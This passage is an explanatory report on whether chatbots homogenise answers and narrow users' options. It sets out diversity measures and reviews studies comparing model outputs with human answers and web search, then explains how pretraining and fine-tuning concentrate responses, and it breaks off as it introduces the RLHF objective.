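# Homogenisation and preference narrowing in conversational AI systems

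## What does it mean for a chatbot to narrow someone's options, opinions or choices?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models of text trained on large collections of writing. People use them to pick a film or a present, learn about a subject, draft an essay or discuss a political question. A library or a page of search results usually gives people several possibilities, while a chatbot often gives one answer or a short list. The same few models also serve many people. Researchers have therefore asked whether using chatbots makes people more alike, and whether it leaves each person with less to choose from.

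In this report, *homogenisation* means that different people's answers, choices, opinions or texts become more alike. *Preference narrowing* means that one person receives or chooses a smaller range of things than before, or than they otherwise would. Both concerns resemble those in an older debate about recommender systems, which use behavioural data to rank videos, songs or products for each user, and the "filter bubble" these systems might create around their users.

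### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) sets out, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. Because of that draw, the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, temperature $t$ changes a token's probability $p_i$ to

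$$p_i(t)=\frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

If three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves these figures unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely token to 78 per cent and cuts the least likely to 2, while a temperature of 2 brings them to 47 and 19. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that as the temperature approaches zero, the model takes the most likely token every time. Higher temperatures bring in rarer tokens and so more varied wording, but not necessarily more varied ideas. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that extra randomness alone did little to widen the set of valid answers that models gave.

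Sampling also explains why an individual user is unlikely to notice this. If a model names the same film 60 per cent of the time, someone who asks once sees only one answer and can't tell how common it is, but about 600,000 of every million people who ask the same question receive that suggestion. To measure a model's *answer diversity*, meaning how varied its valid answers to one question are, researchers have to ask the question many times.

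### Offers, choices and populations

Writers on the subject use "narrowing" for changes in what a model offers, in what its user then chooses or believes, and in what a whole population chooses or believes. Evidence about one of these changes is not enough to establish whether the others occur.

The options a chatbot offers are the easiest to study, because researchers can collect thousands of answers without recruiting participants, but the results depend on how they prompt the model. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish a model's accessible diversity, the range of answers that ordinary prompting produces, from its latent diversity, the range a user can get by repeatedly ruling out answers already given. A model can therefore give a narrow range of answers by default and a much wider one to a user who knows to ask for it.

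A chatbot that suggests a narrow range of options doesn't necessarily narrow what people choose, because they can ignore its suggestions, ask for others, or look elsewhere. Under *delegation*, an AI agent makes the choice itself, so the option it would have suggested is the one it buys or books. When users still choose for themselves, only studies of people can show what they do with a chatbot's answers, and the more convincing studies randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not.

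Inferring a change in a population from changes in individuals is just as uncertain, since individual changes can cancel out and leave the overall distribution of opinion much as it was. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large events in which members of the public held structured discussions about policy. Participants' positions relative to one another changed substantially, while the spread of opinion grew on some issues and shrank on others.

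### Distinctiveness and breadth

*Distinctiveness* is how much a person's choices differ from those of the population. *Breadth* is how varied that person's own choices are. A chatbot can raise one while lowering the other.

In a simple example, four users each have a list of four films, and the films fall into four genres. Without a chatbot, Ana watches two horror films and two comedies, Ben two comedies and two westerns, Carla two westerns and two documentaries, and Dev two documentaries and two horror films. No film appears on more than one list. A generic chatbot, which has no information about the users, gives all four the same list, with one film from each genre. A personalised chatbot, which has their histories, instead gives each user four films from a single genre: horror for Ana, comedy for Ben, westerns for Carla and documentaries for Dev. Again, no film appears on more than one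 list.

| Source of the lists | Genres on each user's list | Users who have each film | Genres on all lists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Generic chatbot | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Personalised chatbot | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The generic chatbot doubles breadth but eliminates distinctiveness, because everyone now has the same films. Distinctiveness survives with the personalised chatbot, but breadth halves. Aggregate figures can hide these changes. As the last column shows, a researcher who pooled the lists and counted genres would find four in every case and report no change.

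The example is contrived, but Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, found the same opposition in an experiment with films, books and podcasts. Using a theoretical model of writing, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) similarly finds that whether writers converge on one norm or each settle into their own depends partly on whether the assistant is shared or personalised. Personalisation can therefore reduce homogenisation across people while narrowing each person's range, and a study of one effect provides little evidence about the other.

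### The measures

**Entropy and the effective number.** When researchers can sort choices or answers into categories, they usually start from Shannon entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of category $i$, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad D=e^{H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $D$ the *effective number*: how many equally common options would be as diverse as the observed mix. A list of two horror films and two comedies has an effective number of 2. With three horror films and one comedy the entropy is 0.56 and the effective number 1.75, since the second genre is present but counts for less. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, prefer the effective number to raw entropy because its ratios mean something: a source that scores 20 is twice as diverse as one that scores 10, whereas entropy runs on a logarithmic scale. Matz and colleagues instead divide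 entropy by the logarithm of the number of available categories, which gives a score from 0 (everything in one category) to 1 (an even spread).

We can also use the effective number to separate the breadth of each person's list from the differences between people. In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, van Dam (2019) explains the rule from ecology that total diversity equals the average diversity within groups multiplied by the diversity between them. If each user is a group, the total for the film genres is 4 for the users' own lists (2 × 2), the generic chatbot (4 × 1) and the personalised chatbot (1 × 4).

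The measure ignores how different the categories are from one another. If a researcher treats ghost stories, slashers, zombie films and vampire films as separate genres, they count as four, the same as horror, comedy, western and documentary. Very different mixes can also produce the same number. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Among the answers that committed to one metaphor, 85 per cent compared time to a river and no other metaphor was anywhere near as common, yet the effective number was 1.86, close to what two equally common metaphors would give. Sample size also affects the result, because rare answers take more samples to appear. With equal numbers of samples, a researcher will tend to underestimate the diversity of the more diverse source. Wright and colleagues correct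 for this by trimming their samples until each covers about the same proportion of its source's full range.

**Average pairwise similarity.** Essays and long answers do not fall neatly into categories, so researchers often compare them through *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text. The numbers act as coordinates, and the aim of the training is that texts with similar meanings end up pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $n$ texts with embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the average over all pairs is

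$$\bar s=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) applies this formula to repeated answers from one model and a version of it to pairs of answers from two different models. In both cases, a higher average means the answers are more alike.

Average similarity between embeddings does not show what the texts have in common, and it can rise simply because the texts are longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. Under one widely used embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, although the comments, authors and topics were the same. The choice of embedding model affects the absolute level even more, with random pairs of comments averaging 0.924,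 0.520 and 0.111 under three models. Embeddings are still a fair guide to what readers perceive. In a small study with 22 annotators, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found a correlation of about 0.8 between embedding differences and human judgements of whether two answers differed in a meaningful way. Language models given instructions on what counts as a difference for each kind of task matched the human judgements more closely, with a correlation above 0.9.

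**Inverse popularity.** Distinctiveness needs a comparison with the population, and the simplest one asks how popular a person's choices are. If $n_i$ is the number of people who have chosen item $i$, then

$$\text{distinctiveness}=-\operatorname{median}(n_1,\dots,n_m)$$

for a person with $m$ items. In the Facebook data that Matz and colleagues used, 12,353 people followed the page for Eminem and 69 the page for Edith Piaf, so a follower of Piaf scores as more distinctive. The weakness is that researchers normally take popularity from existing records. If a chatbot sent all its users to the same obscure film, the score would rise even as the users became identical.

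**The standard deviation of opinions.** Surveys commonly record an opinion as a number, for instance on the scale from 0 to 10 that Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe in their review *Opinion dynamics*. For $n$ people with opinions $x_i$ and mean $\bar x$, the spread is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

A fall in $\sigma$ suggests that people have moved closer together, but it does not show whether they have formed camps. Four people at 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of 2.24. If they gather into two pairs, at 3 and at 7, it drops to 2, so someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the group had converged, even though it had split. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) makes this objection to variance, the square of the standard deviation, as a measure of polarisation. The standard deviation also stays the same if the person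 at 2 and the person at 8 trade places.

### Why every measure needs a baseline

Whether an average similarity of 0.7 between model answers is high depends on the baseline. As Schaeffer and colleagues write, "Homogeneity is a comparative property". They compared model answers under a single embedding model and found a median similarity of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the *same* prompt scored between 0.70 and 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from sharing a question, a language and a format. Comparing more model answers would not show whether models are narrower than people. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a preference for it could reflect a fault in the models or an accurate picture of how people write. Researchers could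 distinguish these explanations only by collecting human answers to the same prompt.

Studies of people also need a *baseline*, which should include a control group as well as a measurement before the conversation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with chatbots, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale among those who discussed policy. This rise was statistically significant on its own, but not at the conventional threshold when compared with the control group (p = 0.07), so it is unclear whether discussing policy with the chatbot caused it.

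The question a study answers depends on its baseline. Comparing a model's answers with human answers shows whether the model is narrower than people are. Comparing it with web search, as Wright and colleagues do, shows whether it is narrower than the tool it may replace. Random selection from a catalogue is a demanding baseline, because Matz and colleagues found that their participants' own choices were less distinctive and less varied than random ones. Researchers who used only that baseline would attribute to chatbots a tendency that people already have.

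### When narrowing is welcome

A smaller range is often what the user wanted, and none of these measures shows whether it is bad. Someone who asks for a short comedy in French, suitable for children, has deliberately ruled out most films. Some questions also have only one right answer. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types on this basis. A model should always give the same answer when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but it has many good answers to choose from when asked to name any Spanish-speaking country. In a mathematics problem, the result should stay the same but the method may vary. When users ask for a riddle or an idea for a Mother's Day present, giving them all the same answer is clearly a defect.

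Kirsten and colleagues distinguish "helpful constraint satisfaction" from "unnecessary epistemic closure", which means shutting off valid alternatives without a reason. They accept that context about a user can properly reduce the number of good answers, but add that several may remain. Cases are harder to judge when the system infers a constraint that the user never stated. If Ana has watched three horror films, she may want a fourth, or she may have had enough of them. Narrowing her options on that evidence is a guess, and it seems reasonable to require more justification for it than for applying a limit she set herself.

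Opinions can converge without harming anyone, as when a group of people drop a false belief and the standard deviation of their views falls. Hewitt and colleagues likewise consider it potentially beneficial when a user changes position after learning the details of a policy. To avoid ruling on which opinions are correct, they judge chatbots against deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. In the polls they drew on, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13, so by this standard some convergence is acceptable and may even be a good sign. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means.

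Narrowing is a loss when valid alternatives would have been useful and the person never sees them. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When Kirsten and colleagues asked several leading models for a proof ten times each, they got Euclid's every time. This is a loss to a student who wants to learn different techniques, though not to one who just needs a correct proof, and it may be a loss to mathematics if a whole generation of students learns the same proof. Individual and group interests can also diverge in writing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* describes how a shared assistant may make each writer easier to understand while reducing the variety of language in the population.

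## Do chatbots give everyone the same answers?

When a question has many good answers, current language models tend to give the same few, and models from different companies often give the same ones. Studies using quite different methods have found this, but their results differ on how strong the tendency is and whether newer models show less of it. Some researchers compare whole answers, while others count single words or individual facts, and very few have human answers to compare with.

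Questions with more than one valid answer are common. Kirsten and colleagues drew 500 short questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify them. GPT-4o put about three-quarters in this category.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also used WildChat, extracting about 26,000 open-ended requests. They picked 100 representative ones and checked by hand that each allowed many answers. They gave these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each, which makes 125,000 answers for the 25 models covered in the main text. They sampled at temperature 1 and excluded only the least likely tokens, which together held at most a tenth of the probability.

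They reported that single models repeat themselves. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

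The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers so that similar ones were close together, and found two clusters. Answers in the larger cluster used the metaphor of time as a river, and those in the smaller one used time as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and also examined answers from 43 of the original models. They got much the same basic measurement but dispute what it means. In their own data, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805.

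Closer analysis did not support the division into two clusters. The two-dimensional plot captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation between embeddings, depending on the subject and the embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a language model read each answer and label its metaphors for time. They found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their 750 answers, followed by a sculptor (18.4 per cent), a pickpocket (16.4 per cent) and a weaver (13.6 per cent). These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers contained several metaphors. In the answers from the original models, the river's share was 90.2 per cent and the weaver's only 3.3 per cent.

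This correction doesn't make the models look much more varied. A good part of the tail came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and five of the 15 models produced most of these lists. The effective number of metaphors is 6.23 with the lists and 1.86 without them. The lists could reasonably be counted, since a user who receives one sees more options. But among answers that give a single metaphor, the river is more dominant than the original description of two clusters implied. Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind thesis, because it produced the least variety within each model of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

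Their second objection concerns the threshold of 0.8. Answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, and many such pairs score above 0.8. The proportion was 20 per cent when a language model decided which answers expressed different ideas, and 32 per cent when a clustering algorithm did. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers repeat an idea. Still, Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2 per cent of all same-request pairs passed the threshold, even with a temperature of 2 and a sampling rule meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the proportion among pairs with different ideas. The figures come from different selections of models and requests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that models repeat ideas as well as formats.

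The evidence that models resemble *each other* is also weaker than it first appears. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be one if each model's answers were most similar to its own other answers, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. A count of eight means that the models overlap but are still partly distinguishable. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 writers working independently.

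Jiang and colleagues still describe two primary clusters in the current text of their paper and do not cite the re-analysis. They do accept, when discussing limitations, that the division into rivers and weavers "may oversimplify the multidimensional nature of creative expression", and that similarity between embeddings may miss some of the variation. They also acknowledge that all their requests were in English.

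### Counting answers directly

Contradictory statements can also have very similar embeddings. Wright and colleagues give the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" inserted, which have a similarity of 0.94. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for answers so short that they either match or don't.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt eight times, in a new conversation each time and with no further instructions. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees, "hammer" 95 per cent of the tools, "rose" 92 per cent of the flowers and "carrot" 92 per cent of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses, and in the median category the top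 answer made up 58 per cent. Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where "honesty" led with 23 per cent. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

The 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the full set, so small or obscure models do not account for the agreement. When Parikh dropped the demand for one word and took the first answer that each reply settled on, "oak" still led with 95 per cent, so that demand does not explain the agreement either. Names were an exception, as the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because "Picasso" is the more natural one-word answer.

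Wording can greatly affect the answers, however. "Diamond" made up 30 per cent of answers when the request was for a gemstone and 88 per cent when it was for a precious stone. People who want the same thing may therefore get different answers if they phrase their requests differently. But in another small test, Kirsten and colleagues changed "a computer scientist" to "any computer scientist" and got almost the same number of names.

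To compare models, Parikh calculates how unexpected each one's answers are given the answers of all the others. Suppose the other models have given $n$ answers in a category, $c$ of them identical to answer $a$, and that there are $V$ distinct answers in all. The *surprisal* of $a$, in bits, is

$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{c+1}{n+V}$$

If the other 104 models have given 832 answers when asked to name a tree, 790 of them oak, and there are ten different trees in all, another oak scores 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model has named scores 9.7. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models. Average scores across all categories range from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

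A model can score highly even if its users all receive similar answers. Unlike most models, which said cheddar when asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs, so everyone who asks it is likely to get that answer. It also named mango as a fruit in all eight runs. Other models, such as WizardLM-2, score highly because their answers vary between runs. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 to 0.94 when Parikh set the temperature to zero, so its most probable answers are quite ordinary.

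When models avoid the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 per cent of the inventor answers other than Edison.

One-word answers are a narrow test. Kirsten and colleagues looked at longer tasks, asking ten models for a poem, a story, a short biography and other pieces about a well-known member of one of six professions, and letting the model choose the person. In ten attempts at the same request, the models chose between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles on a well-known physicist.

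Kirsten and colleagues then compared the names with Wikipedia's lists for each profession. Over thousands of attempts, the ten models together named 6 per cent of the physicists (70 of 1,077), 2 per cent of the composers and 24 per cent of the women philosophers. Low coverage is partly to be expected, because the lists include many people whom few readers would call well known, and a model that drew names evenly from nearly 5,000 composers would not be following the request. The repetition of names is stronger evidence of homogenisation, since Hawking is not the only well-known physicist.

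The models can produce other names when asked. Following the original request with "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in one conversation produced an average of 8.2 different people in ten answers, compared with 2.9 when the original request was made in ten separate conversations. Ten people who each ask once are closer to the second case, so they will typically get about three names between them, without knowing what the others were told.

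It is less clear whether these people would do better to use different chatbots. For one-word answers, switching seems to make little difference, and Parikh describes someone who consults three assistants as drawing three samples from almost the same distribution. Switching looks more useful for some of the mathematical proofs that Kirsten and colleagues collected. Asked to prove Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about prime numbers, Google's Gemini models consistently used induction, while OpenAI's models tended to derive it from a more general theorem of Euler's. A student who used both would learn two methods for this theorem, but would get Euclid's proof from both when asking for a proof that there are infinitely many primes.

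### Comparison with human answers

People are predictable too, and many would also say "oak". To find out how many, Parikh used a set of psychology norms for which American undergraduates listed members of various categories in about 2004. The norms record the share of students who gave each item first, and 20 of the categories match those in the census.

In 18 of the 20, the models' answers were more concentrated. The top answer took 69 per cent on average among models and 36 per cent among students. The models also almost never gave some answers that were popular with people:

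| Category | Answer | Share of students' first answers | Share of models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit | Orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because most of the students named the country they lived in, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

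Each student contributed one first answer per category and each model up to eight, so Parikh repeated the comparison with one vote per model in the 14 categories for which full human figures are available. The gap remained, with an effective number of answers of 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Of the models' votes, 92 per cent went to answers that at least one student had also given, but the two groups had the same most common answer in only five of the 14 categories.

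Parikh cautions that this is not a matched experiment. The students listed as many items as they could, while the models were asked for one. Models also agree more than usual in the 20 categories used, which may exaggerate the difference. But American undergraduates are a fairly uniform group, and a broader sample would probably have given a wider range of answers. Parikh also cites a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, which found that models' responses to creativity tests were far more similar to one another than people's were. Both comparisons suggest that models give a narrower range of answers than people, and together they are better evidence of this than any similarity score without a human baseline. However, they cover only single words and creativity tests, not the essays, advice and recommendations that people usually want from a chatbot.

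Human baselines for those tasks are becoming harder to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the open-ended prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### The range of facts, and web search

A good reply to a question about the Berlin Wall or nuclear weapons usually contains many facts, so two replies can share some facts and differ in others. Wright and colleagues designed their study for such questions, using a five-step method to compare replies from 27 models with web search results on 155 topics. The topics included general subjects, such as marriage and democracy, and people and events from 12 countries.

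1. They put each topic into 200 templates of the kind "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected 1.7 million responses. Each model answered both from its training alone and with retrieval, meaning that it received passages from web pages along with the request.
2. A language model split the responses, three sentences at a time, into separate claims, about 70 million in all.
3. They grouped claims that mean the same. Two claims belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a model trained for that purpose. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell" would count as one claim. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" would count as another, since it implies the first but does not follow from it.
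4. They estimated how much of each source's range the sample had captured, and trimmed the samples to make this *coverage* equal.
5. They computed the effective number of claims for each topic and averaged it over the topics.

The fourth step removes the effect of sample size on the effective number. Wright and colleagues estimate coverage from the claims that turn up only once or twice. If a sample contains $n$ claims, with $u$ groups that occur once and $w$ that occur twice, the estimated coverage $C$ is

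$$C=1-\frac{(n-1)\,u^2}{n\,\bigl(2w+(n-1)\,u\bigr)}$$

With 100 claims, 20 groups that occur once and 10 that occur twice, coverage is about 0.80, so the next claim from that source would have roughly a one in five chance of being new. Many single occurrences suggest that much remains unseen. For each topic, Wright and colleagues found the lowest coverage among the models and randomly discarded claims from the other sources until their coverage matched.

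No model was as varied as an ordinary web search. The first 40 Google results for each topic had an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, 18.7 per cent more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true difference is probably larger, because 40 pages captured relatively little of what the web contains and the researchers could not trim the other sources to the same level. The University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but the difference measured in that direction is about 16 per cent.

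Most models were much further behind. Without retrieval, the estimated average was about 940. Retrieval, which many chatbots now have, added about 660, or roughly 70 per cent. Topics connected with the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those connected with other countries. The gain was also larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across countries). The searches ran from the United States, which may explain part of this pattern.

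Larger models produced a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 220 higher for diversity and large ones about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so reproduce the same material more consistently. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more mistakes. The method counts false claims along with true ones, so a model that gave a different wrong date of birth each time would score well. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity should be read together with accuracy, which they did not measure. Some of the extra claims found in web pages through search may also be wrong or irrelevant.

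To see whose version of events the models gave, they also compared the models' English answers on topics from eight countries with the English Wikipedia and the Wikipedia in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none was the reverse true. The test used only English prompts, so it doesn't show what a user in Seoul would get by asking in Korean. It suggests that when people ask in English, a chatbot may leave out much of what a country has written about itself.

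All these figures describe a large pool of answers, not what one person sees. Wright and colleagues combined the responses to 200 differently worded requests per topic, and an average response contained about 40 claims. Someone who asks once gets a small part of the 2,621, and someone who searches does not read 40 web pages. In the press release, Dustin Wright, the study's first author, says that people are "exposed to the same information over and over again", which goes beyond what the study measured. It found that a population relying on one chatbot would encounter a narrower range of claims than a population reading the top search results, if each group explored its source thoroughly. A study of readers would be needed to tell whether an individual learns fewer different things from a chatbot than from a few minutes of searching.

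### Whether newer models give more varied answers

Wright and colleagues tested models released between late 2022 and August 2025 and found that the range of claims had grown in every family except Qwen. It grew most in the latest releases of Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released the year before. This is the strongest evidence against the common view that models are becoming steadily more uniform.

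Other measures do not show the same improvement. When Wright and colleagues applied the average-similarity method of *Artificial Hivemind* to their own data, most of the trend disappeared, as did the differences due to retrieval and model size. Only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 stood out. Schaeffer and colleagues also found no sign that newer models' metaphors were less similar on average.

Parikh found that newer models across six major families gave more conventional one-word answers, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once small models were compared with small ones and large with large. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families did become more conventional. Average surprisal, which is lower when answers are more common, was 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.24 bits for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models in the census. Claude models also became more conventional until their fifth generation,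 when several of them moved away from the common answers.

The GPT family has therefore moved in opposite directions on two measures. This can happen because the effective number of claims reflects how much detail a model brings into many long answers, while surprisal reflects how far its first choice differs from other models' choices. A new model could write a more varied set of essays about trees than its predecessor and still answer "oak" when asked to name one. Newer models may thus have become better for someone reading about a subject but no better for someone who wants a single suggestion. Even the improvement for readers is uncertain for the chatbots now in use, since Wright and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.

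## Why do models' answers concentrate on a few options?

Developers build a chatbot in stages, first *pretraining* a network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Next, developers train it on examples of good answers, and then on ratings or automatic checks of its own answers. Some publish a copy of the model after every stage, so researchers can see which stages make its answers less varied. In these open models, pretraining already makes some answers much more likely than others, and later training makes the model give those answers almost every time. It is much less clear why models from different companies concentrate on the *same* answers.

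### What pretraining leaves behind

The variety of a base model's answers depends heavily on the prompt. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, 100 times each. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. With a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the completions were varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then added a typical chatbot greeting, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the same words. With the greeting, 87 per cent of Llama's metaphors described time as a river, while 85 per cent of OLMo's and 76 per cent of Qwen's described it as a thief. Answers on the other four subjects were less concentrated, with the most common image accounting for between 16 and 56 per cent.

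These were base models that nobody had yet tuned to be assistants, so Fortier and colleagues conclude that the concentration begins in pretraining. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, though, and the greeting may simply prompt a base model to imitate them. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to converge. But the answers also converged when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors and no greeting, so imitation of chatbots is probably not the whole explanation.

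Parikh avoided the problem of prompting base models for answers by reading their probabilities directly. For each category in the one-word census, he took the handful of answers that the 105 chatbots gave most often and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. This matched the chatbots' most common answer in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

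Models do not simply repeat the most common words. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Of the answers given in each category, the chatbots' top answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models picked answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would make up 12 per cent of answers on average, but it made up 63 per cent. Fortier and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which images would dominate. How often texts offer a word *as an example* of its category might be a better predictor, but the origin of these preferences is still unknown.

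### Learning to answer like an assistant

In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers. Each step makes the example answer more probable. *TMS* (2026) points out that, because probabilities add up to one, this must make other answers less probable, including good ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning raised first-attempt accuracy but sharply reduced the entropy of the answers.

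In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tracked how training changed models' answers on 15 tasks that call for a random choice, such as rolling a die. They started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to a drum roll. The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. For example, one opening made 7 the most likely digit, while another made it 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the models produced nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the opening, and it closely matched one of the 100 distributions the base model had produced. Later training stages mostly shifted more probability to the answers that were already most likely.

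The resulting preferences can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice between options, tuned models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time. In some cases the gap between two options' scores exceeded 14, which makes one over a million times as likely as the other. Doubling the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1, so a user can't restore the variety by raising it.

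To find out whether fine-tuning creates preferences or only brings them out, Fortier and colleagues ran an experiment on the training data itself. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five subjects or the images under study. Teaching the format alone was enough to produce a favourite image for every subject except hope. In separate runs they added a single metaphor for each subject:

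- If the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent.
- If it used the sixth most common image, the share stayed between 1 and 12 per cent.
- If it used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up, and 48 per cent of its metaphors for time were still rivers.

Fortier and colleagues' own follow-up found that fine-tuning can introduce a preference, although they conclude that it can only amplify one. The model learned the sandwich answer once it appeared five to seven times among the roughly thousand examples. The experiment shows that a familiar answer takes far less training than a strange one. It covers only one small model and one kind of request, and commercial developers use far larger sets of examples.

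Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to that data whether they start out too varied or not varied enough. How varied a model's answers are after fine-tuning therefore depends largely on how varied the training examples are.

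### The objective behind tuning on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn a higher reward. To stop it drifting too far, they penalise differences from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, the objective is

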